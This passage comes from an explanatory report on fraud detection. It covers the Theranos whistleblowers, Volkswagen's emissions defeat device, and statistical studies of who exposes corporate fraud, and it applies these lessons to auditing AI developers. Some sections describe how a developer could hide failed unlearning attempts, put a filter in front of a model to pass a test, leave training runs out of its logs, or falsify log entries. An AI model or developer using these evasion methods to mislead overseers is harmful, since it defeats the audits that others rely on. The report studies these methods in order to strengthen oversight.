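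Under cross-examination, Cheung agreed that she had mostly run experiments for others to analyze, and that unresolved failures stopped the laboratory from releasing patients' results. She maintained that staff did not always follow the written procedures. While at Theranos, she had taken her concerns to laboratory managers and company leaders, and had refused to run a patient's hepatitis C sample on the Edison. She left after Balwani questioned her qualifications and told her to process samples without question.

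Her colleague Tyler Shultz was a grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. In March 2014 Tyler wrote to New York's state health department under a false name and described how Theranos handled proficiency samples. An official replied that the practice amounted to cheating. Tyler emailed Holmes with his concerns, received a contemptuous answer from Balwani, and resigned. He and Cheung also told his grandfather, who sided with Holmes.

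Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, had the most authority of the three. He had asked Holmes to delay the 2013 launch because the tests were not ready, and he kept raising complaints about inaccurate results. He left in November 2014 after forwarding work emails to his private account.

### How the story reached print

In early 2015 a pathologist and blogger who doubted Theranos's claims tipped off Carreyrou, then a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*. The tip led him to Rosendorff, who became his main early source. Rosendorff could explain how the laboratory worked, but one former employee's word was not enough to publish. Carreyrou found Shultz and Cheung, who independently confirmed much of Rosendorff's account, and Shultz gave him emails, including the exchange with New York.

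Carreyrou also looked for evidence outside the company. Doctors in Arizona, where Walgreens sold the tests, told him about alarming results that other laboratories had contradicted. He had his own blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, a large conventional laboratory, and Theranos marked four values as abnormal that LabCorp found normal. Results vary from one draw to the next, so a single comparison proves little, but this one was consistent with what the doctors and former employees had told him.

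Theranos's lawyers threatened the reporter's sources and had investigators follow some of them. When *Journal* staff asked how many tests ran on the company's own device, the Edison, the lawyers would not answer, calling it a trade secret. The newspaper reported on October 15, 2015, that at the end of 2014 the Edison had handled only 15 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered.

### What the inspectors found

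Carreyrou reported in *Bad Blood* that a state inspector who visited the Theranos laboratory in 2013 saw the conventional machines upstairs but not the Edisons, which were in a separate room downstairs.

In September 2015, before the *Journal* article appeared, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced that month and knew what to look for. In January 2016 CMS sent Theranos a list of deficiencies and said one of them put patients in "immediate jeopardy," which means it was likely to cause serious injury, harm or death, according to KQED's *WSJ how Theranos put patients in immediate jeopardy*. The finding concerned blood tests including prothrombin time, which measures how fast blood clots and helps doctors set doses of blood thinners.

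Fortune (2016) reported that the inspectors found Theranos had kept testing patients despite erratic quality control, which affected 81 patients over six months. According to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*, only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories that the government surveyed had a deficiency of this kind.

The paperwork had given little protection. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Sunil Dhawan* shows that Dhawan, who replaced Rosendorff part-time, signed reports stating that the Edison's tests were valid without ever seeing the device run one. His successor, Kingshuk Das, decided that the device was unsuitable for clinical use. Theranos voided about 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Kingshuk Das*.

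CMS rejected Theranos's first attempt to make corrections in March 2016, as Dark Daily (2016) reported. In July it revoked the laboratory's license and banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. The company closed in 2018.

### The Theranos convictions in late 2026

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors. It acquitted her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three other investor counts. That July a separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those involving patients.

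The appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025, along with an order to repay $452 million. Holmes received 135 months in prison, which a judge cut to 123 months in 2026 after a change in sentencing guidelines. According to The News International's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes approved for halfway house move next year* (2026), she is due to leave prison for a halfway house in August 2027. She has asked President Trump for clemency. Balwani is serving 155 months and petitioned the Supreme Court in May 2026.

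### How Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in the United States as clean. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, and the US limit for these cars was about 0.043 grams per kilometer. One type of equipment for removing NOx, a trap in the exhaust, uses extra fuel, and another uses a urea solution that has to be topped up.

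Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, where the driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Anyone who knew the schedule could predict the test conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that Volkswagen had installed software of a kind regulators call a defeat device. It monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If the readings matched the official test, the software ran the NOx controls fully. On the road, it switched to settings that made them much less effective.

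The laboratory's measurements were accurate. As at Theranos, the regulators had measured something the customers did not get.

### Measuring cars on the road

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, wanted someone to test European diesels on American roads. It was not looking for fraud, and its officials told Reuters that they had expected American diesels to be cleaner because US rules were stricter (*VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*). Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

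Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust during driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* compares the results from five California routes, covering highways, cities and a mountain road, with the legal limit. The paper does not name the manufacturers, but two cars were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, and the third was a BMW X5. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, tested the Volkswagens on the official test cycle in its own laboratory.

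| Car | NOx control | On the road, relative to the limit | On the official laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea | At or below it, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The engineers looked for obvious explanations, but none of the cars showed a fault code, and all had low mileage. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions on the road. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the NOx limit but stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control.

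These measurements did not prove fraud. The BMW's result on the mountain road shows that a car without a defeat device can exceed the limit in hard driving, and the researchers warned against generalizing from three cars. ICCT (2014) gathered road data that autumn on diesels in Europe, where weak rules had left manufacturers many ways to pass the test legally and pollute more on the road. ICCT (2015) distinguished between exploiting such loopholes and using an illegal defeat device, as Volkswagen had. Emissions alone could not always show which a manufacturer had done.

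### From the study to the admission

The researchers finished their report in May 2014, and CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the gap. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December it began recalling nearly 500,000 US cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.

CARB tested updated cars in May 2015 and found that they still emitted too much NOx on the road. It also devised a new laboratory test that ran one part of the official cycle over and over. NOx emissions rose as the test went on. This was stronger evidence than the road tests because the laboratory conditions stayed the same, so hills or traffic could not explain the rise.

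Volkswagen could not sell its 2016 diesels in the United States without regulators' approval, and they refused to give it until the company explained the results. According to facts Volkswagen accepted when it later pleaded guilty, an employee disobeyed his superiors' instructions in August 2015 and told California officials that the cars behaved differently under test. The company formally admitted to regulators on September 3 that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA made this public on September 18, sixteen months after the study and about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale. Four days later, Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

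Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers, said that luck played a major role in the discovery and credited CARB with carrying the investigation forward. The method itself did not depend on luck, however. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) describes how the university later used the same combination of road and laboratory tests on five Fiat Chrysler diesels.

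Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

### What insiders and outsiders needed

At Theranos, the decisive evidence came from people who had worked in the laboratory. They had to see the false practice, understand the rules well enough to know it was wrong, and find someone outside the company who would check their account. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Balwani's lawyer, Coopersmith (2026), writes that the government never obtained the company's full database of patient results and quality control. He argues that the main evidence against the technology at trial was therefore the testimony of two laboratory scientists. He has an interest in making the prosecution look weak, but the missing database shows how much can depend on witnesses when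 a company's records are unavailable.

Insiders don't always come forward. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software as early as 2006, but their managers told them to continue, and nobody warned the public.

The West Virginia engineers did not need an insider because anyone could buy or borrow the car. They measured its emissions with an instrument that Volkswagen did not control, compared the readings with a legal limit, and drove on roads where the software did not recognize that the car was being tested. They still needed a regulator that could demand an explanation from Volkswagen.

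Some outsiders eventually tested Theranos in a similar way. In 2015, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two conventional laboratories. They reported in March 2016 that Theranos marked results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the other two did. Such a comparison can reveal unreliable results, but it can't show which machine produced them or what happened to the proficiency samples.

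### Which claims about the virology model outsiders could test

In the invented example from the first section, a developer reports that its model scored no better than guessing on virology questions after one unlearning run. Outsiders could test the released model, much as the engineers tested the Jetta, by writing 200 new four-choice questions. Guessing would get about 50 right, so a model that got 120 right would still have virology knowledge, despite the developer's report.

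A low score would be less informative, because the developer might have put a filter in front of the model that blocks virology questions while the knowledge remains in the weights. If people can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can also see the questions and change the model between tests. Volkswagen could not alter a borrowed Jetta during a road test. Outsiders who can download the weights have much more control over the test conditions.

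No test of the released model could reveal the three failed attempts. Each attempt started from the same checkpoint, so the released weights would be identical if the failures had never happened. An investigator would need the developer's records or an account from someone who was there.

The later fine-tuning changed the weights, so anyone with both the checkpoint that passed the test and the released model could see that they differ. But only the developer has that checkpoint. Outsiders with just the released model might notice that the virology knowledge had returned but not learn why, unless they could detect the fine-tuning from the model itself.

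If the developer had reported a second virology test it never ran, running the test afterward might not expose the lie, because outsiders could use the same questions and get exactly the score the developer had made up.

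## Who finds corporate fraud across many cases

Famous cases such as Enron, Wirecard, Theranos and Volkswagen may not be typical of how fraud is uncovered. Researchers have therefore studied hundreds or thousands of cases to see which detection channels are most common. They have also looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changed how closely people watched one group of companies but not another.

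### Counting who exposed 216 alleged frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders sued as a group over misleading statements. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so the list probably missed few frauds that became public and mattered to investors. It also included many weak suits, which the researchers had to remove.

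They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, because companies that size have enough money to attract lawyers. That left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, such as those over how banks allotted shares in new offerings. Finally, they dropped 14 cases in which the company had made an optimistic forecast and could not have known then that it would prove wrong. This left 216 cases.

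These frauds are only alleged, because the companies settled before any verdict. They did so partly because directors' and officers' insurance does not pay out when a court finds fraud. Some managers may have only been grossly negligent or made honest mistakes.

The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to identify whoever set off the events that exposed the fraud, who is not always the person the press calls the whistleblower. For Enron, they chose Jonathan Weil's September 2000 article over Sherron Watkins. That choice is debatable because the article raised suspicions without proving anything.

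A research assistant and at least one of the authors coded each case separately, and the authors coded all the cases again a year later. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the event they had picked, so investors seem to have learned something important then.

Short sellers rarely announce themselves, because a company can sue a known short seller or cut off their access to information. Dyck and colleagues therefore checked how heavily investors had bet against each company in the three months before the fraud came out. If the bets were more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level, far outside normal variation, they credited the case to short sellers. This rule raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. The companies themselves had announced 10 of the 17 added cases.

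By the adjusted count, managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. The table shows who revealed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines, with a cap so that a few very large cases such as Enron do not dominate.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
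| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| External auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking companies' accounts, together exposed 26 frauds. Employees also exposed 26. Industry regulators exposed almost as many, often during work unrelated to accounting. For example, a drug regulator inspecting a factory may find a problem that the company has also hidden from its investors.

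Journalists were much better at exposing large frauds than small ones. This makes sense, since a scoop about a well-known company does more for a reporter's career than one about an obscure company. *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times* exposed ten of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers uncovered. The press is less likely to expose a more technical fraud at a smaller company.

The table probably understates the role of employees. Dyck and colleagues credited the press only when an article did not attribute its information to anyone else, even an anonymous source. They would therefore credit employees for a story that quoted unnamed laboratory staff. But if a reporter left an employee's tip out of the article, they would credit the press, and later readers could not tell that an employee had been involved.

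### Inside access, rewards and retaliation

Employees often learn about a fraud by doing their jobs. One of the whistleblowers in the sample, George Galatis, was an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, where a concern about safety standards led to the fraud's discovery. A short seller has to search published accounts for the same kind of information, and there may be nothing to find.

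Dyck and colleagues tried to measure how much inside access matters. For each of the 152 frauds, they treated the ten groups in the table as candidates and estimated which traits made a group more likely to expose it. Groups without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. When the researchers gave more weight to large frauds, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that outsiders will make the effort to investigate when the stakes are high enough.

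However, the estimate is rough because only two of the ten groups, employees and auditors, usually got their information from inside the company. Any other difference between those two groups and the other eight would also show up as an effect of access.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on behalf of the US government over a fraud against it, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. If the government recovers $10 million from a hospital that billed it for treatments it never gave, a nurse who brought the suit could receive $1.5 million to $3 million. An employee who exposes false accounts that mislead only investors cannot bring such a suit under this law.

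The government pays for a large share of US health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to have a claim. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds in the sample (41%) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%), a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the healthcare gap. A smaller share of healthcare suits failed the filters for weak cases (13 of 30, against 272 of 471 elsewhere), which is evidence against the idea that rewards encourage people to make things up. Employees in other regulated industries were no more likely than average to expose fraud, which suggests that a stronger duty to speak up in sensitive industries doesn't explain the gap. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would bring staff closer to the people committing the fraud. Industries with fewer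 layers did have more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

Rewards are therefore a good explanation, but far from proven. The result depends on seven cases, and nobody assigned rewards to industries at random. Doctors and nurses may feel a duty to patients that bank clerks do not feel to depositors, and comparing against regulated industries in general is a crude way to rule that out.

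Whistleblowers also risked their careers. Among those whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In ten of the 27 employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined closely, the whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Even Jim Alderson, who received $70 million from a *qui tam* suit against the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years.

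Employees without a *qui tam* claim found it hard to make any money from exposing fraud. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares but stopped when he realized this broke insider-trading rules. He gave information to a short seller, who did not pay him, and to a newspaper, which refused to pay. A law firm gave him a small consulting contract. Meanwhile, he could not find another job, and somebody broke into his home.

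All of these people chose to speak, presumably because they thought it was worth the consequences. As Dyck and colleagues point out, their experience probably makes whistleblowing look better than it would have been for those who stayed silent.

In July 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened protection for employees who report accounting problems. Employees' share of outside detections fell from 18% before the act (21 of 114 cases) to 13% after it (5 of 38). There are too few cases to show that the protection failed, but there are reasons to expect little from it. Protecting an employee's current job does not make other companies want to hire them, and it does not help if the employer goes bankrupt.

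The auditors' share of cases rose from 6% (7 of 114) to 24% (9 of 38). Over the same period, Arthur Andersen collapsed, auditing standards on fraud became stricter, and audit committees took over from managers in hiring auditors. The figures don't show which of these changes mattered most.

An auditor who exposed a fraud risked losing the client. Half of the 16 auditors who did so lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15% when somebody else exposed the fraud and 5% among large companies in general. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that exposing fraud won these firms new clients. Auditors therefore have a reason to keep quiet. Researchers later addressed this incentive in a randomized experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing how companies' auditors were chosen and paid.

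In a summary of their paper, Dyck and colleagues argued for extending financial rewards to people who report corporate fraud in general. Congress partly did this in 2010, when it created a reward program at the SEC.

### Frauds against an employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, publishes a much larger count. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 and then described in a survey.

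Tips first brought 43% of these frauds to light, far more than any other method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and so nearly a quarter of all detections. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and vendors 11%. Internal audit departments found 15% of the frauds, managers' reviews 13%, and external audits 2%.

That last figure is a poor measure of external auditors' performance, because most of these cases have little to do with what external auditors promise to find. In 90% of them, someone stole or misused their employer's property. For instance, a purchasing manager might approve invoices from a company she secretly owns. The median loss from such cases was $100,000, far too little to be material in the accounts of a large company. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. These had a median loss of $1 million and typically lasted 24 months before anyone found them, twice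 the median for all cases.

Whether a tip stops a fraud also depends on who the victim is. When a purchasing manager steals from the company, her superiors usually want to know, and a tip to them may be enough to stop her. ACFE reports that whistleblowers who did not use a formal hotline most often went to their direct supervisor. At WorldCom, the chief financial officer and the controller gave the orders, so an accountant who told his superiors was telling people who already knew. The ACFE figures are good evidence that people inside and around a company notice wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence that a company's own procedures will catch its top managers.

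### What a count of detected frauds leaves out

Both counts include only frauds that somebody found, and the list of lawsuits includes only those that became public. The share of cases a channel uncovered is therefore a poor measure of how effective it is at finding fraud.

Suppose 100 companies start to falsify their accounts. Auditors notice 40 of the frauds in draft accounts, and the companies correct them before publication. Of the other 60, employees later expose 12, auditors expose 3, and 45 stay hidden. A researcher who counts public cases will find 15 and credit employees with 80% of them, even though auditors caught 43 frauds in total and employees caught 12. The researcher would also miss any company that never attempted fraud because it expected an auditor to catch it.

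In most of their analysis, Dyck and colleagues left out the frauds that companies revealed themselves, because boards and internal controls may stop many others that never become public. Their count can still show who tends to step in after a company's own controls have failed.

Detected cases may also misrepresent which methods of fraud are most common. In the ACFE survey, 19% of cases involved creating false transactions in the accounting system, and 12% involved deleting or omitting transactions. Fabricated entries might be more common than missing ones, but missing entries are also harder to find, so more of them may never have reached a fraud examiner.

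The list of lawsuits also leaves out frauds at companies without publicly traded shares, and frauds that don't lower the share price enough for shareholders to sue. Many AI developers have no publicly traded shares, and one that hid a training run might cause investors no loss. Even a perfect count of securities fraud would therefore be little help in estimating how often AI developers hide activity like this.

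### Using Andersen's collapse to estimate hidden fraud

Researchers can estimate how much fraud goes undetected by studying companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) did this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* using the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies.

When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for the next Enron among these companies. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have behaved better in anticipation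 of the extra scrutiny.

Suppose there are 90 frauds among 1,000 former Andersen clients and 90 among 1,000 other companies. If close scrutiny exposes all 90 in the Andersen group and ordinary scrutiny exposes 30 in the other, then ordinary scrutiny detects 30 out of 90 frauds, or one third. The researchers don't need to find the 60 hidden frauds, because they can infer the total from the Andersen group.

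They made the calculation with four different measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases that came to light | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed, directly or indirectly | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder suits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement actions over accounting | 59 | 0.52 |

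The researchers' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two measures, which cover the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is most likely to find. An auditor is less likely to discover, for example, that a company secretly fixed prices with a rival, which could lead to a shareholder suit. The combined measure has weaknesses too. It includes only 21 frauds that auditors exposed, and a company can correct its accounts without having committed fraud.

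The method depends most on the assumption that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before Andersen collapsed. Given Andersen's reputation, it is natural to worry that its clients committed more. If they had committed 90 frauds and the other companies 60, then the 30 that came to light among the other companies would be half of those companies' frauds, not a third.

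Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption on data from 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients were not significantly more prone to fraud than other companies on any of eight measures, including statistical scores that flag suspicious accounts. Earlier research had found that clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, used more aggressive accounting, but a separate comparison of Texas companies found no significant difference.

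They also repeated the calculation for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest, they should still have stood out in those years. The two groups were almost the same for corrected accounts (a ratio of 1.12) and SEC actions (0.98). The ratio for shareholder suits was 0.63, which was not statistically different from 1 but was also not far from the original 0.47. The estimate from shareholder suits therefore deserves less trust than the one from corrected accounts.

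The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. It almost certainly missed some, as about a quarter of these clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. Missed frauds would make the true detection rate lower. If each imaginary group had 120 frauds and close scrutiny found 90, ordinary scrutiny would have found 30 out of 120, or a quarter. So if fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny detects at most one third of frauds.

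The researchers then estimated how common fraud is, including fraud that is never detected. In an average year, about 3.4% of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. They divided this by 0.33 to get about 10%. The 3.4% comes from shareholder suits, and dividing it by the 0.47 for those suits would have given about 7%. Under either estimate, some large companies with clean public records are committing fraud.

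### What happened when local newspapers closed

Natural experiments can also test one channel at a time. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined what companies did after a local newspaper closed. It was unclear beforehand whether a closure would change their behavior, because local papers have few reporters and depend on advertising from local businesses, which earlier research had found they cover too favorably.

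Heese and colleagues gathered 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 factories, stores and other sites between 2000 and 2017. The rules covered workplace safety, pollution, labor law and fraud, among other things. They compared the change in violations at sites where a local newspaper had closed with the change at sites where none had. If violations rise from 10 to 12 in a town whose paper has closed, and from 10 to 11 in similar towns that still have one, the estimated effect of the closure is one extra violation.

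In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The increase was mostly in counties that had only one local newspaper to begin with, and at sites belonging to better-known companies, which the press covers most. One would expect both patterns if companies were reacting to the loss of reporters.

A failing local economy could still have both closed the newspaper and pushed companies to break rules. To address this, the researchers used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers as it expanded across the country. Its arrival in an area made a newspaper closure more likely but gave local factories no particular reason to break safety rules. Closures linked to Craigslist were also followed by more violations.

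These figures, too, include only violations that regulators detected. If newspapers also help regulators find violations, regulators would miss some after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than 1.1%. The study mainly shows that newspapers deter misconduct, an effect that a count of exposed frauds can't measure. It is weaker evidence about concealed accounting, because most of the violations were of other kinds.

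### The disputed experiment on short sellers

The evidence on short sellers looked likely to be the strongest, because the SEC had run a randomized trial. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. For decades, US rules had made this harder while a price was falling. If the last sale was at $28.05 and buyers were now offering $28.00, a short seller on the New York Stock Exchange could not sell at $28.00. From May 2005 to July 2007, the SEC suspended these rules for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and medium-sized US companies.

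*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) reported that these pilot companies became more likely to be caught for frauds they had started before the trial. Their use of "discretionary accruals," the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment rather than cash received, fell during the trial and returned to its earlier level when the trial ended. The results suggest that short sellers both expose fraud and discourage it.

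*The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 60 papers have credited the same trial with effects on everything from research spending to workplace safety. With so many studies of one event, some will report an effect by luck, just as repeated unlearning attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Researchers who try several versions of a test and publish only the one that shows an effect would add more false results.

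Black and colleagues also doubted that the trial could have had such effects. By 2005, the rules delayed short sales by a few minutes on most of the exchanges that applied them, and some trading venues did not apply them at all. That delay matters little to an investor who expects to wait months for a fraud to be exposed. The researchers found no increase in bets against the pilot companies and no fall in those companies' share prices.

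Black and colleagues searched the business press and the letters that the SEC received about the trial, and found no sign that managers objected to it. This is some evidence against Fang and colleagues' proposal that fear alone might have changed managers' behavior. Black and colleagues then retested the main results of four leading studies, including the fall in discretionary accruals that Fang and colleagues had reported. They used a larger sample that followed the SEC's selection rules more closely, and found minimal support for any of the four results.

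The finding about frauds that began before the trial is a separate result, but it has the same problem. If the trial did not increase short selling, it is hard to see how it would have led short sellers to expose more fraud. Short sellers may still be good at spotting troubled companies, since earlier research found that shares they bet against heavily tend to do badly afterward. The trial may not have changed their behavior enough to measure their effect on fraud.

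### Where the counts and experiments agree

The evidence for the press's role is the most consistent. In the study of frauds at large companies, journalists exposed 13% of the cases, or almost a quarter when larger cases counted for more. Another study found that companies broke more rules after local newspapers closed. The two studies cover different kinds of misconduct and very different newspapers, so the same error is unlikely to affect both.

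Auditors can evidently find much more fraud than they usually do when they have a strong reason to distrust a company's accounts. They exposed few frauds in ordinary years, but the ratio of 0.29 means that they exposed fraud about 3.4 times as often at Andersen's former clients as at other companies.

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group in the count of large companies, and they supplied more than half of the tips in the ACFE survey, which covers mostly different frauds. The evidence that rewards lead employees to report fraud is weaker. The healthcare comparison uses the same 152 cases as the count, so the two are not independent, and no experiment here varied the rewards employees could expect.

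The count for short sellers is the most uncertain, because 17 of their 22 cases come from the researchers' rule about unusual trading. Dyck and colleagues got similar results with other rules, but heavy short selling before a disclosure can also mean that somebody else had tipped off the traders. The one large experiment that might have settled the question is now in doubt.

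## Why routine audits missed the fraud

The auditors who took over Andersen's former clients found far more fraud than auditors usually do, so ordinary audits were evidently missing some detectable fraud. They missed it partly because of how a standard audit works and partly because of who hires the auditor. Some auditors also did poor work.

### Evidence supplied by the company

Auditors rely mostly on records that a company's own staff give them. WorldCom's managers denied Andersen access to the computerized ledger and gave it altered schedules. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had also withheld the documents on Chewco's cash reserves.

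Asking for more records of the same kind does not help much, which is why the 200 million transaction records Wirecard gave KPMG proved so little. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar weakness in the lighter audits of AI developers, where auditors would rely heavily on information from the company.

Missing information does not explain everything that Andersen approved, however. It knew how the Raptors worked, because it had advised Enron on their accounting.

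### Documents taken as genuine

Under the old version of ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, auditors could accept documents as genuine unless they had a reason not to. The revised version drops that sentence. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper on the revision, describes a sharp disagreement over the change. Accounting firms feared that people would now expect them to authenticate documents. Regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from ISA 200, a more general standard, but the board left that question to another project.

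The change is smaller than one might expect from the debate about it. As before, auditors must investigate if they come to believe that a document may be false, but they do not have to design tests to look for forgeries.

Forgery was central to only one of the three accounting frauds described earlier. Wirecard's auditors received false bank documents. The Chewco papers were genuine, and WorldCom's accountants had no documents to support their largest false entries. Better forgery detection might have exposed Wirecard sooner, but it would have helped little at the other two companies.

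### Samples, and entries that no sample can find

To see how much a sample can reveal, suppose an AI developer's log lists 1,000 training runs, five of the entries are false, and an auditor picks 60 entries at random. The first false entry has a 940 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 939 in 999 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

(940/1000) × (939/999) × (938/998) × (937/997) × (936/996) ≈ 0.73

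If five of 1,000 entries are false, an auditor who checks a random sample of 60 has about a 27% chance of drawing at least one of them. If 50 were false, the chance would be about 96%. A sample of 60 can therefore show whether a company keeps careless records, but it will probably miss a few deliberate falsehoods. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the five, the auditor would need to check about 450 entries.

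Drawing a false entry helps only if the check exposes it. If each check catches a false entry half the time, the auditor's chance of finding any of the five false entries falls to about 14%. If each check catches a false entry one time in ten, the chance is about 3%. If the auditor only compares the log with a settings file that the same employee falsified, the auditor will probably find nothing.

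Now suppose all 1,000 entries are true, but the developer did five more runs and never logged them. Checking every entry would reveal no problem. As with the café's paper cups, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the records of the system that assigns chips to jobs. If that system lists 1,005 jobs, a computer can compare the two complete lists, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. The difficulty is getting a second list that the people who kept the log could not also edit.

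Financial auditors face the same problem when they test ledger entries. The revised ISA 240 requires them to obtain evidence that the set of entries they choose from is complete for the whole period. IAASB staff explain that without this evidence, auditors cannot know whether they are testing the right set.

The false entries at WorldCom were few but enormous, so sampling is a weak explanation for why the audits missed them. An auditor with the full ledger could have sorted it by size and asked for the paperwork behind the largest entries, but Andersen did not have the full ledger.

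### Managers who override controls and predict the tests

Companies use controls to prevent false entries, for example by requiring a second employee to approve each payment. Auditors often test these controls and, if they work, check fewer individual transactions. This saves time but gives little protection against a finance director who can order both employees to approve a false payment. At WorldCom, the chief financial officer told the accountants which entries to make.

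Auditing standards have long treated this kind of override as a serious risk at every company. So they require auditors to test ledger entries and look for bias in managers' estimates, even when the controls seem sound.

Managers can also learn what the auditor usually checks. In a 2003 complaint, the SEC alleged that accountants at HealthSouth, an American hospital company, knew their auditors questioned additions to a facility's assets only above a certain amount, and kept each false addition below that amount. Andersen similarly missed the fraud at WorldCom because the company's figures stayed steady.

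Under the revised ISA 240, auditors must build some unpredictability into their response to fraud risks, both in their overall approach and in particular tests. They might visit a different warehouse or test accounts they would normally ignore. The IAASB left auditors to judge how much unpredictability to include, so a firm could meet the requirement with small changes that a dishonest manager would hardly notice.

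### What Enron paid Andersen

Andersen was judging the accounting for Enron deals that it had been paid to advise on. The Powers committee found that the firm had billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

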